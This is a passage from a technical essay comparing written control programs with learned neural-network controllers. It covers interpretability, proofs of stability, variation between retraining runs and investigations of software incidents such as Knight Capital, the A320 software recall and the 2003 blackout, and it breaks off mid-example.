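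In July 2024, Virginia's grid lost about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand in an event that involved a real conflict of this kind, between the grid's automatic attempts to reconnect a faulty line and the data centres' rule for counting voltage dips. Each function made sense for its owner, and an engineer could have read both programs in full and found nothing wrong with either. To foresee the event, the engineer would have had to work out how the grid's reconnection attempts affected the voltage that the data centres measured.

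*Simon on complexity* (2013), a later commentary, identifies a weakness in Simon's 1962 theory that helps to explain such cases. The theory left out nonlinearity, which can turn a small difference into a large one and so make it hard to separate the influences of connected parts. Control programs are full of thresholds, which are nonlinear in this way. Starting the second pump lowers suction by only 0.1 bar, which is usually too little to matter, but when suction is already down to 0.55 bar, that drop stops both pumps.

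Engineers can search for conflicts by checking every pair of functions that affect the same equipment or measurement. Ten functions make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950, which is tedious but feasible to check. A conflict that needs three functions could be in any of 161,700 combinations of those 100. Once engineers find a conflict between written functions, they can usually identify the functions involved and change one. For the two tanks, a rule that lets only one pump run at a time would be enough.

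### Boxes in 62 controllers

Evidence on how engineers divide up real controllers is scarce. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) compared 31 traditional controllers with 31 they classed as AI-enabled. All 62 were built in Simulink, a program in which engineers draw a controller as a diagram of connected blocks and group the blocks into boxes called subsystems. The researchers sorted the blocks by type and counted them.

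Subsystems and their connections made up 69 per cent of the blocks in the traditional controllers and 72 per cent in the AI-enabled ones. By this measure, controllers with a learned component are just as neatly divided as the others, but most of their blocks are outside that component. In Yusuf and Gaaloul's example of an electric motor controller, a single learned block replaces the formulas that set the current, and the rest of the diagram stays the same. The count also shows only where engineers drew boundaries, not how strongly the parts on either side affect each other.

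The two groups differed more in their use of blocks that limit a signal or make it respond nonlinearly. One such block might stop a valve from opening more than 80 per cent. These blocks appeared in 32 per cent of the traditional controllers and 13 per cent of the AI-enabled ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that engineers of AI-enabled controllers have moved safety limits out of the diagram and into training, through penalties in the reward and the design of the simulator. The tank network's penalty B is a limit of this kind.

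The figures for each type of controller make that conclusion less secure:

| Type of controller | Models | Models with limiting or nonlinearity blocks |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 11 | 8 |
| Planning ahead with a model | 6 | 0 |
| Linear formula that minimises a cost | 4 | 1 |
| Switching between defined states | 3 | 1 |
| Conditional logic | 7 | 0 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 23 | 0 |
| Other deep networks | 3 | 2 |
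| Fuzzy logic | 5 | 2 |

The 23 reinforcement-learning models all use the same standard scaffold, so they are closer to one design than to 23 independent ones. Among the other eight AI-enabled controllers, four have limiting blocks, a higher share than in the traditional group. Five of the eight use fuzzy logic, which works with graded conditions such as "rather warm" and rules that people often write by hand.

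The seven conditional-logic controllers, which are the most like the tank program, also have no limiting block. They may still have limits, because the study counts a comparison such as `suction < 0.5` as logic. The models also came from open-source collections and benchmarks, so they may not represent industrial practice. The study gives good evidence that a common way of building reinforcement-learning controllers includes no separate limiting block, but much weaker evidence about learned controllers in general.

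Yusuf and Gaaloul also showed screenshots of 12 of the models to 13 practitioners. Most could tell which controllers were traditional and which used AI, but only five recognised the neural network in a steam-condenser controller, where conventional blocks surrounded it. The practitioners rated limiting blocks more essential in the AI-enabled controllers than in the traditional ones (3.1 against 2.5 out of 5), although fewer of the AI-enabled controllers have them. Yusuf and Gaaloul suggest that the practitioners mistook blocks that only process signals for safety limits. The sample is small, but the mistake is plausible and could lead an assessor to approve a controller because of a protection it does not have.

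### Training a policy to have parts

Groups of neurons may be better parts to look for than single neurons, which seldom mean anything in isolation and are too numerous to examine in a large network. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) takes this approach to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Its method changes the training to encourage modules, which are groups of neurons that perform a function together, then detects the modules and identifies what each one does.

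For the tank network, an engineer could carry out these three stages as follows:

1. Add a small penalty to the reward for every connection in the network, so that training removes connections that contribute little.
2. Sort the hidden units by the inputs they still use. Three units might now respond only to suction, and the other 13 only to level and hour.
3. Switch off the three suction units in the simulator. If the pump now runs without water but still fills the tank before dawn as usual, the engineer has found the part that protects it.

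The paper shows that changes to training can produce functional modules in policy networks, so a learned controller can have separable parts. These networks were trained in a way that encouraged modules, so an ordinary policy may not have them. Similarly, Newman argued that large programs stay understandable when developers take the trouble to divide them, and someone training a network can take that trouble too. Doing so may make the policy worse, since a penalty on connections could also remove useful ones.

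### Replacing the weights with rules

Another approach leaves the network as it is and looks for written rules that behave like it. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) did this for small networks that classify medical cases, each with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. The method starts with 100 candidate sets of if-then rules and scores each set by how often it gives the same answer as the network. It then combines and alters the better sets, and repeats the process for 200 generations.

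The resulting rules can be very short. On a breast cancer data set, the first version of the method produced an average of 39 conditions. When Kodavanti and colleagues also rewarded shorter rules, the average fell to 1.5, and the rules were just as accurate on ordinary cases.

An engineer who wants to understand the network would mainly care about fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the network agree. The search maximises fidelity, but the published results instead compare the rules and the network with the correct diagnoses. Because there are only two possible answers, these results still set limits on fidelity. If the network is right in a share *p* of cases and the rules are right in a share *q* of the same cases, then

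```
p + q − 1  ≤  fidelity  ≤  1 − |p − q|
```

For networks trained on the middle 80 per cent of the data, before the reward for brevity, this gives:

| Test cases | Network correct | Rules correct | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, ordinary values | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, extreme values | 75.9% | 90.9% | 66.8% to 85.0% |
| Diabetes, ordinary values | 74.9% | 72.0% | 46.9% to 97.1% |

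In the first row, the network made no mistakes, so whenever the rules were wrong they also disagreed with the network. In the second row, the rules were much more accurate than the network. Kodavanti and colleagues reasonably treat this as an advantage, because a doctor wants correct diagnoses. But it is a defect for someone trying to find out what the network does, because the rules give a different answer from the network in at least 15 per cent of these cases.

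These were medical classifiers, and a controller would be a harder test. If the tank network makes a decision every five minutes, it makes 288 a day, and rules with 94.7 per cent fidelity would get about 15 of them wrong. Most of these errors might be harmless, such as starting the pump five minutes late. But if suction is low in only one step in 10,000, rules that leave out suction could still reach 99.99 per cent fidelity, even though the response to low suction is the most important thing about the controller.

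Choosing the test inputs differently would help. In another experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues did not use the training data and instead gave the network random inputs from across the range of each measurement. The rules became less accurate on real cases, dropping from 94.7 to 92.7 per cent for the ordinary breast cancer cases, because the search also had to match the network's outputs for inputs that were rare in its training data. For the tank, random inputs would include low suction often enough for the rules to reflect it. An owner who has the weights but not the vendor's training data could use this method.

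### Attempts at a complete account

The most ambitious efforts to take networks apart have concerned language models, which are far larger than the controllers in plants and buildings. A team at the AI company Anthropic had the long-term aim of understanding such models fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more immediate problems.

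Neither change proves that a full account is impossible. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and detect it as it happens. A language model's size alone would make it hard to understand, so these teams' choices are weak evidence about a valve controller with a few hundred units.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that researchers merely assume an AI model reasons through specific processes that people could grasp. A similar assumption could fail even in a network as small as the 81-parameter one, where four units jointly protect the pump. Each step of the calculation is simple, but the network may have no part that corresponds to "protect the pump".

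So learning does make a difference here, apart from size. People who write a large program have to divide it up because they cannot keep all of it in mind, and the divisions remain in the code for later readers. A training algorithm adjusts all the weights together, so separate parts appear only by chance or because engineers arranged for them. Engineers can do this in at least some networks, so learning does not always produce this opacity. Written functions can also interfere with each other through the plant they control, even when they are separate in the code. The second claimed difference is therefore one of degree, though it can be large when nobody designed the training to produce separate parts.

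### Proofs about the whole loop

An assessor can sometimes prove something about the whole controller without taking it apart. For the tank network, checking up to 697 regions of inputs can establish that it never runs the pump when suction reads under 0.5 bar. That proof covers one decision at a time, but many important requirements concern what happens over hours, as each action changes the plant and therefore the controller's next measurements. A proof of such a requirement has to cover the network and the plant together, in a loop.

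The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the plant is from its target and that falls whenever the plant is not there. Suppose a variable-speed pump has to hold the tank at 3.0 m. Let *e* be the level minus 3.0, and let the network choose the rate *φ(e)* at which the level changes. Take *V = e²*. This is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and its rate of change is

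```
rate of change of V = 2 · e · φ(e)
```

This is negative whenever *φ(e)* and *e* have opposite signs, which means the network lowers a level that is too high and raises one that is too low. Proving this for every level in some range around the target proves that the tank will settle at 3.0 m from any starting level in that range.

Real plants have several interacting quantities, and finding a suitable *V* by hand is hard. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, train a second network to serve as *V*. Their method has five steps:

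1. Fit a model of the plant to recorded data, using a list of mathematical terms that must include all those that govern the plant.
2. Train the controller and *V* together, with a penalty wherever *V* fails to be positive or fails to fall.
3. Search for states that break these conditions, add them to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds no more, have a program called a solver divide the whole range of states into small boxes. For each box, the solver calculates limits that the true values cannot exceed. If these limits satisfy the conditions, the box passes. Otherwise, the solver divides it further, until it passes or becomes too small to divide.
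5. Check a small region around the target separately. Both *V* and its rate of change approach zero there, so the solver's limits are too loose to settle the matter.

If the solver finds a possible violation, training resumes. If every check succeeds, the result holds for every state in the range, which testing cannot establish because there are infinitely many of them.

The proof applies to the fitted model, and to the real plant only if the model is right, although Hu and colleagues extend the method to allow for some error in the data. The fifth step also needs an upper limit on how sharply the system's response bends near the target. They estimate this limit from closely spaced samples and could miss a sharper bend between two of them, so this part of the argument is very strong evidence but slightly short of proof.

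### How large a controller a proof can cover

Proofs about a single decision have covered networks with a few hundred units, such as those designed for aircraft collision avoidance. Proofs about loops are harder, and Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, say that methods for them still have limited practical use for systems with many variables or over long periods. They attribute this mainly to the nonlinearity that networks introduce.

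Extra variables are a problem for a solver that divides the range of states into boxes, because each one multiplies the number of boxes. With 100 intervals for each variable, two variables make 10,000 boxes and six make a trillion. The solver can use larger boxes where the conditions are easy to satisfy, but the number still tends to grow quickly.

Long periods cause a different problem for methods that calculate, step by step, every state the plant could reach. At each step, the program encloses the possible states in a simple shape that is slightly too large, and carries the excess into the next step. If each step makes the shape a further 5 per cent too wide, after 100 steps it is about 130 times too wide. The calculation may then include dangerous states that the real plant could never reach, and the proof fails even though the controller is safe.

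Xu and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee from a statistical method called conformal prediction. In its simplest form, an engineer simulates 99 runs under randomly chosen conditions and records how close each came to danger. If the next run comes from the same range of conditions, the chance that it will come closer than all 99 is at most one in 100. The method works for a controller of any size because it treats the controller as a black box. But the guarantee does not cover conditions outside the simulated range, such as debris in the tank's inlet if the simulator never includes any. Xu and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simple model of a car, a far smaller system than a distillation plant.

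### Safety without reasons

A stability proof can succeed with very little information about how the controller works. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, train controllers for plants with linear dynamics and accept one only if it then passes a separate stability check. In a typical case, the check uses the weights but assumes only that each unit's output lies between zero and its input. Many different response curves satisfy this condition, so the same proof would cover a second controller with the same weights and different curves of this kind, even if the two acted differently from moment to moment.

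The tank is a smaller example of this. The proof that the level settles at 3.0 m requires only that *φ(e)* always has the right sign. Suppose that at 3.4 m the network lowers the level by 0.31 m an hour. The proof would also hold if the rate were 0.1 or 0.5 m an hour, so it cannot explain why the rate is 0.31.

Proofs about written programs have this limitation too. A proof that the three-line program never overrides the suction test does not explain why the lower level limit is 2.0 m. But an engineer can find the line containing that limit and ask what it is for. With the network, an assessor may have everything needed to approve the controller, while the maintenance engineer still doesn't know which weights to change to alter one response without affecting the others.

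## What changes when code is updated and when a network is retrained

An engineer who cannot tell which weights to change usually retrains the controller, which means running the learning process again with new data or settings to replace its parameters. The third claimed difference is that retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere, whereas an edit to rule-based code changes little beyond the edited lines.

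### One line or 81 numbers

Suppose the waterworks wants a larger reserve and asks the engineer to raise the tank's start level from 2.0 to 2.2 m. In the written program, one line changes:

```
old:  ELSIF level < 2.0  THEN pump := ON
new:  ELSIF level < 2.2  THEN pump := ON
```

A reviewer can see from the code that the edit changes the command only when the pump is off, suction is at least 0.5 bar and the level is between 2.0 and 2.2 m. But the code doesn't show every consequence. The level now swings over 1.8 m instead of 2.0 m, so with steady demand the pump starts about 11 per cent more often, and the reviewer can't tell from the code whether the motor can withstand that.

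For the network, the engineer changes 2.0 to 2.2 in the reward and trains again from new random weights. All 81 numbers come out different, but comparing them with the old ones reveals very little. The output is a sum over the 16 hidden units, and the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. Anyone could shuffle the units, moving each one's weights along with it, in

```
16! = 16 × 15 × 14 × … × 1 ≈ 2 × 10^13 ways
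```

without altering a single decision. Doubling a unit's three input weights and its constant, then halving its output weight, also leaves the behaviour as it was. Two files can therefore differ in every number and describe the same controller.

Controllers with nearly identical files can also make different decisions. If the output is −0.001 in some situation, adding 0.002 to the constant *d* starts the pump. Since *d* is used in every decision, the same change could flip others at any hour.

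### Equal scores, different behaviour

Retraining a network would probably produce a different policy even if the engineer left the reward unchanged. Training begins from random weights and takes its examples in a random order, and nobody can tell by inspection which policy a given set of starting weights and order will produce. This matters because policies with good scores can behave differently from one another.

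D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that models with equally good test scores can behave differently in other conditions. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. To detect the problem, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They then ran stress tests, which probe particular abilities or unfamiliar conditions. Models with the same score on the ordinary test diverged on the stress tests in every application examined, including medical imaging and language processing.

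These models classify or predict, but the tank's controller could have the same problem. In the faulty simulator described earlier, where suction is low only in the evening, one training run may learn to respond to suction and another to the hour, with the same score. If the installed network responds to suction and its replacement responds to the hour, an owner who asked only for a higher start level would also get a pump that can run dry at night.

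D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar case in which misleading training data lead every model to the same mistake. With underspecification, some training runs produce a network that behaves correctly and others don't, so the old network's success in a stress test is no evidence about the new one.

### How much training runs of a controller differ

Engineers can make training repeatable. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, trained a simulated drone to hover. Five runs with the same seed produced networks that were identical in every parameter. With five different seeds, no two corresponding networks were identical, and the standard deviation of the final scores was about 7 per cent of their average. Repeatability required a simulator that applied every action at exactly the right moment. In a more usual arrangement, where the simulator and the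 learning program exchange messages, varying delays made even identical trials diverge.

A fixed random seed lets someone recreate an old network, but it doesn't keep a retrained network similar to the old one. If the reward changes, training can diverge from the original run within the first few steps.

Behaviour also varies more between training runs than scores show. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran standard algorithms ten times on each of 18 simulated control tasks. The policies scored well but chose very different actions. When the task was to make a simulated cheetah run, one policy began with a small hop, another with a walk, and a third with a medium hop and then a larger jump.

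Hussing and colleagues also reduced this variation. Each run trains two networks to estimate how good an action is. Where their estimates differ, the method keeps the policy closer to choosing at random, so that separate runs don't settle early on different behaviour. This cut the measured difference between runs by a factor of about 100. At the strictest setting, one of the two algorithms lost about 5 per cent of its performance and the other more than 10 per cent, and learning took longer.

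Variation between training runs can determine whether a robot works. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares ways of training a cheap robot arm by imitation. Two of its policies were of the same type and learned from the same demonstrations by the same recipe, but one reached a ball in 7 of 10 attempts and the other in 2 of 20. Another type of policy showed no detectable difference between training runs.

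Engineers can also make use of the variation. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some policies for putting a peg in a hole learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again. This worked in simulation but was prone to fail on a real robot, where the timing was less exact. The researchers therefore trained several policies, added random errors to their actions and kept the one that still succeeded most often. They found that this test predicted real performance well.

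These experiments, on drones, robots and simulated bodies, show how much policies can differ even when the task stays the same. None of them compares an installed plant controller with a successor trained for a slightly different purpose, which is the comparison the tank's owner needs.

### Policy churn

Behaviour also shifts during a single training run. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied programs learning to play Atari video games. They found that a single update of the weights typically changed the program's preferred action in about 10 per cent of situations. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000. Late in training on Pong, when play had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 per cent of situations.

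Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn as the change in a network's outputs for inputs that were not in the latest batch of training examples:

```
churn = average distance between new output and old output,
        over a set of inputs outside the batch
```

Churn happens because the network uses the same weights in different situations. Suppose a batch for the tank contains only evening situations, and training on it raises one hidden unit's output weight by 0.1. If that unit has the value 5 at three in the morning, the network's output at that hour rises by 0.5. An output that was −0.3 becomes +0.2, and the pump starts in a situation that the batch didn't include.

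In reinforcement learning, these side effects can build on each other. Many algorithms train one network to estimate the value of actions and another to choose them. Tang and Berseth describe how unintended changes in each network distort the next update of the other. They penalised changes in the outputs for a separate batch of inputs, which reduced churn and often improved learning. Schaul and colleagues found far less churn when they replaced deep learning with a simple linear model, so the network's structure seems to be a large part of the cause.

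A controller's policy stops changing once its weights are frozen. But an engineer who stops training one update later may install a policy that scores the same yet acts differently in many situations. This effect is probably smaller for most plant equipment than the Atari figures suggest. The Atari programs pick one of up to 18 actions, so a tiny change in estimated values can switch the action, whereas a valve controller might only move the valve from 40 to 41 per cent open. The tank's pump is closer to the Atari case because it is either on or off.

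Retraining can start from the old weights instead of random ones. This should keep the new policy closer to the old one, but churn can still occur at levels below 2.0 m or above 2.2 m.

### An old function on the eighth server

Edits to written code can have distant effects too. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that followed a software update and lasted about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the events. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings. The software was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It controlled no physical plant, but it followed written rules and acted without waiting for approval.

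The fault took nine years to assemble:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg depended on a counter to tell it when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote code for a new trading scheme to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on.
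4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one.

When orders with the flag arrived, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders were complete, and 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made Power Peg start on those as well.

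A reader could not have seen the danger in the lines that Knight changed in 2012. Those lines worked correctly wherever the technician had installed them, but one server still had the old code. A reviewer who noticed the reused flag would also have learned that the update was meant to delete Power Peg, and could reasonably have concluded that reuse was safe. When Knight changed the code in 2005, however, someone who searched for everything that used the counter would have found Power Peg. According to the SEC, a retest in 2005 could have exposed the disabled counter, and a second person checking the installation in 2012 could have prevented the loss.

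Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, but someone who knew the code could have used the name in the error to start looking for the problem.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising in smooth air when its nose pitched down without a command from the pilots. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes an alert in which Airbus told airlines that one type of flight-control computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. The computer moves the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

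On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency order requiring airlines to replace the A320 flight control software L104 with an earlier version, L103+, before affected aircraft carried passengers again. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that operators of some 6,000 aircraft rushed to change the software over a weekend. L104 was a safety improvement intended to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

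EASA (2026) later called the problem "a susceptibility introduced by a software update". But its *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) lists a computer malfunction only as a possible contributing factor in what happened on the JetBlue flight. According to the notice, the fault could, in the worst case, move the elevator far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

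Solar radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains how software can make this more or less dangerous. Daniels, who helped write the aviation software standard DO-178C, once worked on landing-gear software that kept three copies of every critical value. If radiation corrupted one copy, the program restored it from the other two. Aircraft also run the same calculation on several computers or channels and compare the answers. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that had neither protection, but as of May 2026, investigators had not published a cause.

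A new line in the tank program could introduce the same weakness. Suppose the engineer stores the start level in memory as 220 centimetres instead of writing 2.2 into the code. In binary, 220 is 11011100. If radiation flips the first bit, the stored number becomes 92, and the pump won't start until the level falls below 0.92 m. The line is logically correct, so a reviewer would see the danger only by asking what happens if the stored value changes by itself.

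If Daniels is right, an expert in radiation faults who was looking for a missing safeguard might have seen the danger in the changed lines of L104, but a reader who checked only the logic would have found nothing wrong. Radiation can also corrupt a network's weights, so this hazard doesn't favor either kind of controller.

### Freezing the weights

Defenders of learned controllers can reply that a network with frozen weights changes only when someone installs a new version, which the owner can test, postpone or refuse. The old file remains available, and reinstalling it restores the old behaviour exactly, provided nothing else has changed.

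In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished between "locked" algorithms in medical devices, which always give the same result for the same input, and "adaptive" ones, which keep changing in use. The draft aviation standard for machine learning likewise covers only networks that do not change in service. An assessor's proof that the tank network never pumps with low suction holds as long as the network's 81 numbers stay the same. If the network kept learning on site, the next update could invalidate the proof.

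Regulators distinguish locked controllers from adaptive ones, whether the controller is learned or written. A learned controller is locked if its weights are frozen. Part of a rule-based system can be adaptive, because some conventional PID loops adjust their own gains while they run.

Freezing a network has a drawback, because pumps wear, sensors drift, towns grow and electricity prices change. Suppose the tank's pump raised the level by 0.5 m an hour when it was new. If it started at three in the morning with the level at 2.6 m, the tank reached 4.0 m in 2 hours 48 minutes, just before cheap electricity ended at six. Once wear reduces the rate to 0.4 m an hour, filling takes three and a half hours. The frozen network still starts the pump at three, so the tank is at only 3.8 m when the price rises.

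The written program does not assume a particular pump speed. It also takes longer to fill the tank once the pump has worn, but it was not designed to finish by six. A learned policy often performs better because it fits the plant closely, and for the same reason it needs attention sooner when the plant changes. A finely tuned PID loop has this weakness too.

*ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (appliedAI, 2025) describes a project on industrial plants in which a neural network models the plant. The developers update this model at regular intervals so that the controller can learn new strategies as conditions change. The operator can also change the controller's objective after training.

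Designers may be able to avoid some retraining by making a setting an input to the network. If the tank's designers had made the start level a fourth input, and trained the network with many different values of it, the engineer could have raised it to 2.2 m without changing the weights. The network would need 16 more weights, for 97 parameters in all. But the designers would have had to guess which settings people would later want to change, and someone would still have to check that the network responds properly to each.

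Frequent retraining is also a problem for operators, who learn how automation behaves largely by watching it. Many pilots in the Boeing survey took months to become comfortable with their automation, so an operator whose controller changes every three months might never become comfortable with it.

### Comparing the old version with the new

The natural safeguard is to run both versions side by side and look for differences. For the tank, an engineer can make the comparison complete. The old and new networks have 32 hidden units between them, so 32 flat surfaces divide the space of inputs into at most

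```
1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 = 5,489 regions
```

A computer can check each region, as in the proof for low suction, and find every combination of level, suction and hour at which one network would run the pump and the other would not. The engineer can then see whether the networks differ only where the new start level should make them differ, or also elsewhere, such as at three in the morning with low suction.

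This answers the third claimed difference for small networks. Retraining scatters changes more than editing a line does, but with effort a reviewer can find every change in a network this small. In a large written program like Knight's, an edit can have effects that the edited lines don't show. The difference is therefore one of degree, but it is still substantial, because a reviewer can start from the edited lines of a program but has to look everywhere in a retrained network.

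For larger networks, complete comparison soon becomes impossible, and engineers have to sample. They can use regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on a new version to find anything that has stopped working. This is routine for written code and works equally well for networks. Engineers can also replay recorded measurements through both versions. At one decision every five minutes, a year of records from the tank gives 105,120 decisions. If the versions disagree on 1 per cent of these, someone has to explain about 1,050 cases.

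Agreement is harder to interpret. If two versions agree in 300,000 situations drawn at random, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree in fewer than one in 100,000 situations drawn the same way. But the remaining disagreements could all be dangerous. If suction is low in one step out of 10,000, a year's records contain about ten such steps. If the main usually runs low in the evening, perhaps none of those steps occur at night.

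Different comparisons have different blind spots:

| Comparison | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying old records | Changed responses to common situations | Rare situations, and those that only the new version would lead to |
| Running both in a simulator | Effects that build up over hours | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Proof for every region | Any breach of a stated limit by a small network | Bad behaviour that no requirement covers |
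| Trial at one site | Effects of real equipment | Rare events, and conditions at other sites |

Online businesses can test new versions more easily than plants can. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a system that decides when to send notifications and retrains its policy every day. The system automatically estimates how well a new policy would do, using data that the old one generated. Promising policies then go to a fraction of users, and a PID controller keeps the share of notifications sent close to that of the system they replaced. According to the survey, a policy trained only on old records can greatly overvalue actions that the records never contain. This is one reason for the live trial. A company with 100 similar tanks could try a new network on one first, but a town with a single tank can't, and a bad decision there does more harm than an unwanted notification.

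### Approving changes in advance

If every new set of weights needed a full review, owners might keep using an outdated network. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA, when it approves a medical device, to also approve a plan for future changes to it. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without applying again.

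A similar plan for the tank might allow retraining twice a year for pump wear and new electricity prices, with the same inputs and the same 16 hidden units. Each new network would have to pass the proof for low suction, replay last year's records and spend a month in shadow mode, like the hotel's valve controller. The engineer would train five networks with different seeds, since large disagreements among them would mean that the reward and simulator had left some of the controller's behavior undetermined. If the new version performed badly, the operator would restore the old one.

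An assessor who approves such a plan accepts a procedure for producing networks that don't yet exist. The proof would catch every future network that pumps with low suction, whatever its seed, but the plan protects much less against behaviour that nobody thought to test. It also gives the maker a reason to set tolerances by averages. A rule that at most 2 per cent of decisions may change would allow thousands of harmless five-minute shifts, but also a new response to the ten most important steps of the year.

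A plan also has to cover installation, the step that failed at Knight. A technician who opened the eighth server could have found Power Peg there by name, but last year's weights and this year's are both columns of numbers, so the check on a learned controller must be automatic. Engineers can compare checksums, short codes that almost certainly change if any number in the file changes. Matching checksums confirm that every site has the approved network, but someone must also check that each site's sensors are connected to the inputs the network expects.

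## Finding the cause after an accident

However carefully people approve a new version, a controller will sometimes do damage, and somebody then has to find out why. The fourth claimed difference is that investigators can do this for rule-based code but not for a learned policy. A full reconstruction answers four questions:

1. What did the system do?
2. Which part of it did that?
3. Why was that part as it was?
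4. What change would prevent a repeat?

The tank's written program is an easy case. Suppose the pump burns out because of the line that an engineer added during commissioning and forgot to remove. An investigator sees in the log that the pump started at three in the morning with suction at 0.2 bar. Searching the code for the pump's name, the investigator finds `IF hour = 3 THEN pump := ON`, which comes after the suction test and overrides it. The engineer remembers adding the line to test the motor, and deleting it fixes the fault. Real investigations of written code have taken weeks or years, and some never answered all four questions.

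### A fault that needed a few milliseconds

On 14 August 2003, a power cut spread from Ohio through the north-eastern United States and into Canada, affecting about 50 million people. The official inquiry put most of the blame on the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, which had let trees grow too close to its lines, but software also played a part. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*, FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped without any sign of failure while three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The operators trusted their screens and discounted phone calls warning of trouble. The alarm program only informed people, so it was not a controller, but it was conventional written code. Its maker later described how the company found the fault.

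Investigators could establish fairly easily what the software had done. Johnson's *Establishing Public Policy as a Primary Cause of Engineering Failure* gives the timeline. The control room lost its alarms at 14:14, and the main server failed at 14:41. The backup ran the same software, restarted the alarm program in its failed state and went down at 14:54. The system paged an IT engineer three times, but the IT staff did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08, but the alarms stayed off because only a more thorough restart would have restored them.

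It took about eight weeks to find the part responsible. Half a dozen people at the manufacturer, GE Energy, worked with the utility and outside consultants on an alarm routine of about a million lines. At first they could not even exclude a computer worm that was spreading that week. The cause turned out to be a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program act in an unlucky order. For example, two parts might add alarms to the same list:

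```
Part A reads:   the next free slot is 7
Part B reads:   the next free slot is 7
Part A writes its alarm into slot 7
Part B writes its alarm into slot 7, over the first one
```

In GE's program, two processes could write to the same data at once. Each was correct when it ran alone, so a reader who checked them separately would have found nothing wrong. On 14 August they corrupted the data, and the alarm program went into an endless loop. The fault was very hard to reproduce because the two processes had to coincide within milliseconds. The team reproduced it by inserting delays into the code while feeding it alarms. If a collision is possible for only two milliseconds, a one-second delay makes that window about 500 times longer and a collision that much more likely.

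GE attributed the flaw in the code to a programming error, but didn't explain how the error arose or why reviewers missed it. Mike Unum, a manager at GE, said the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug, and doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed the makers of critical systems for neglecting research on how to design robust software. The two views are compatible. Tests are unlikely to hit such a narrow gap, but programmers can design software so that two processes never write to the same data at once.

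The search for the fault took roughly a year of one person's work, after which GE sent a patch to more than 100 utilities. AI tools could now do much of the reading faster, but engineers would still want to reproduce the failure before trusting an explanation of it.

### A valid flight plan and two missing checks

The failure of Britain's flight-planning software on 28 August 2023 was much easier to reproduce, because one message caused it every time. The software belongs to NATS, which runs air traffic control over the UK, and picks out the British part of each flight's route. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the Civil Aviation Authority, describes how the software processed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

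Eurocontrol, the European organisation that distributes flight plans, had added extra waypoints to the route, as it normally does. The software found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave. It accepted an exit point only if the same code also appeared in the airline's original plan:

```
entry:               APSOV
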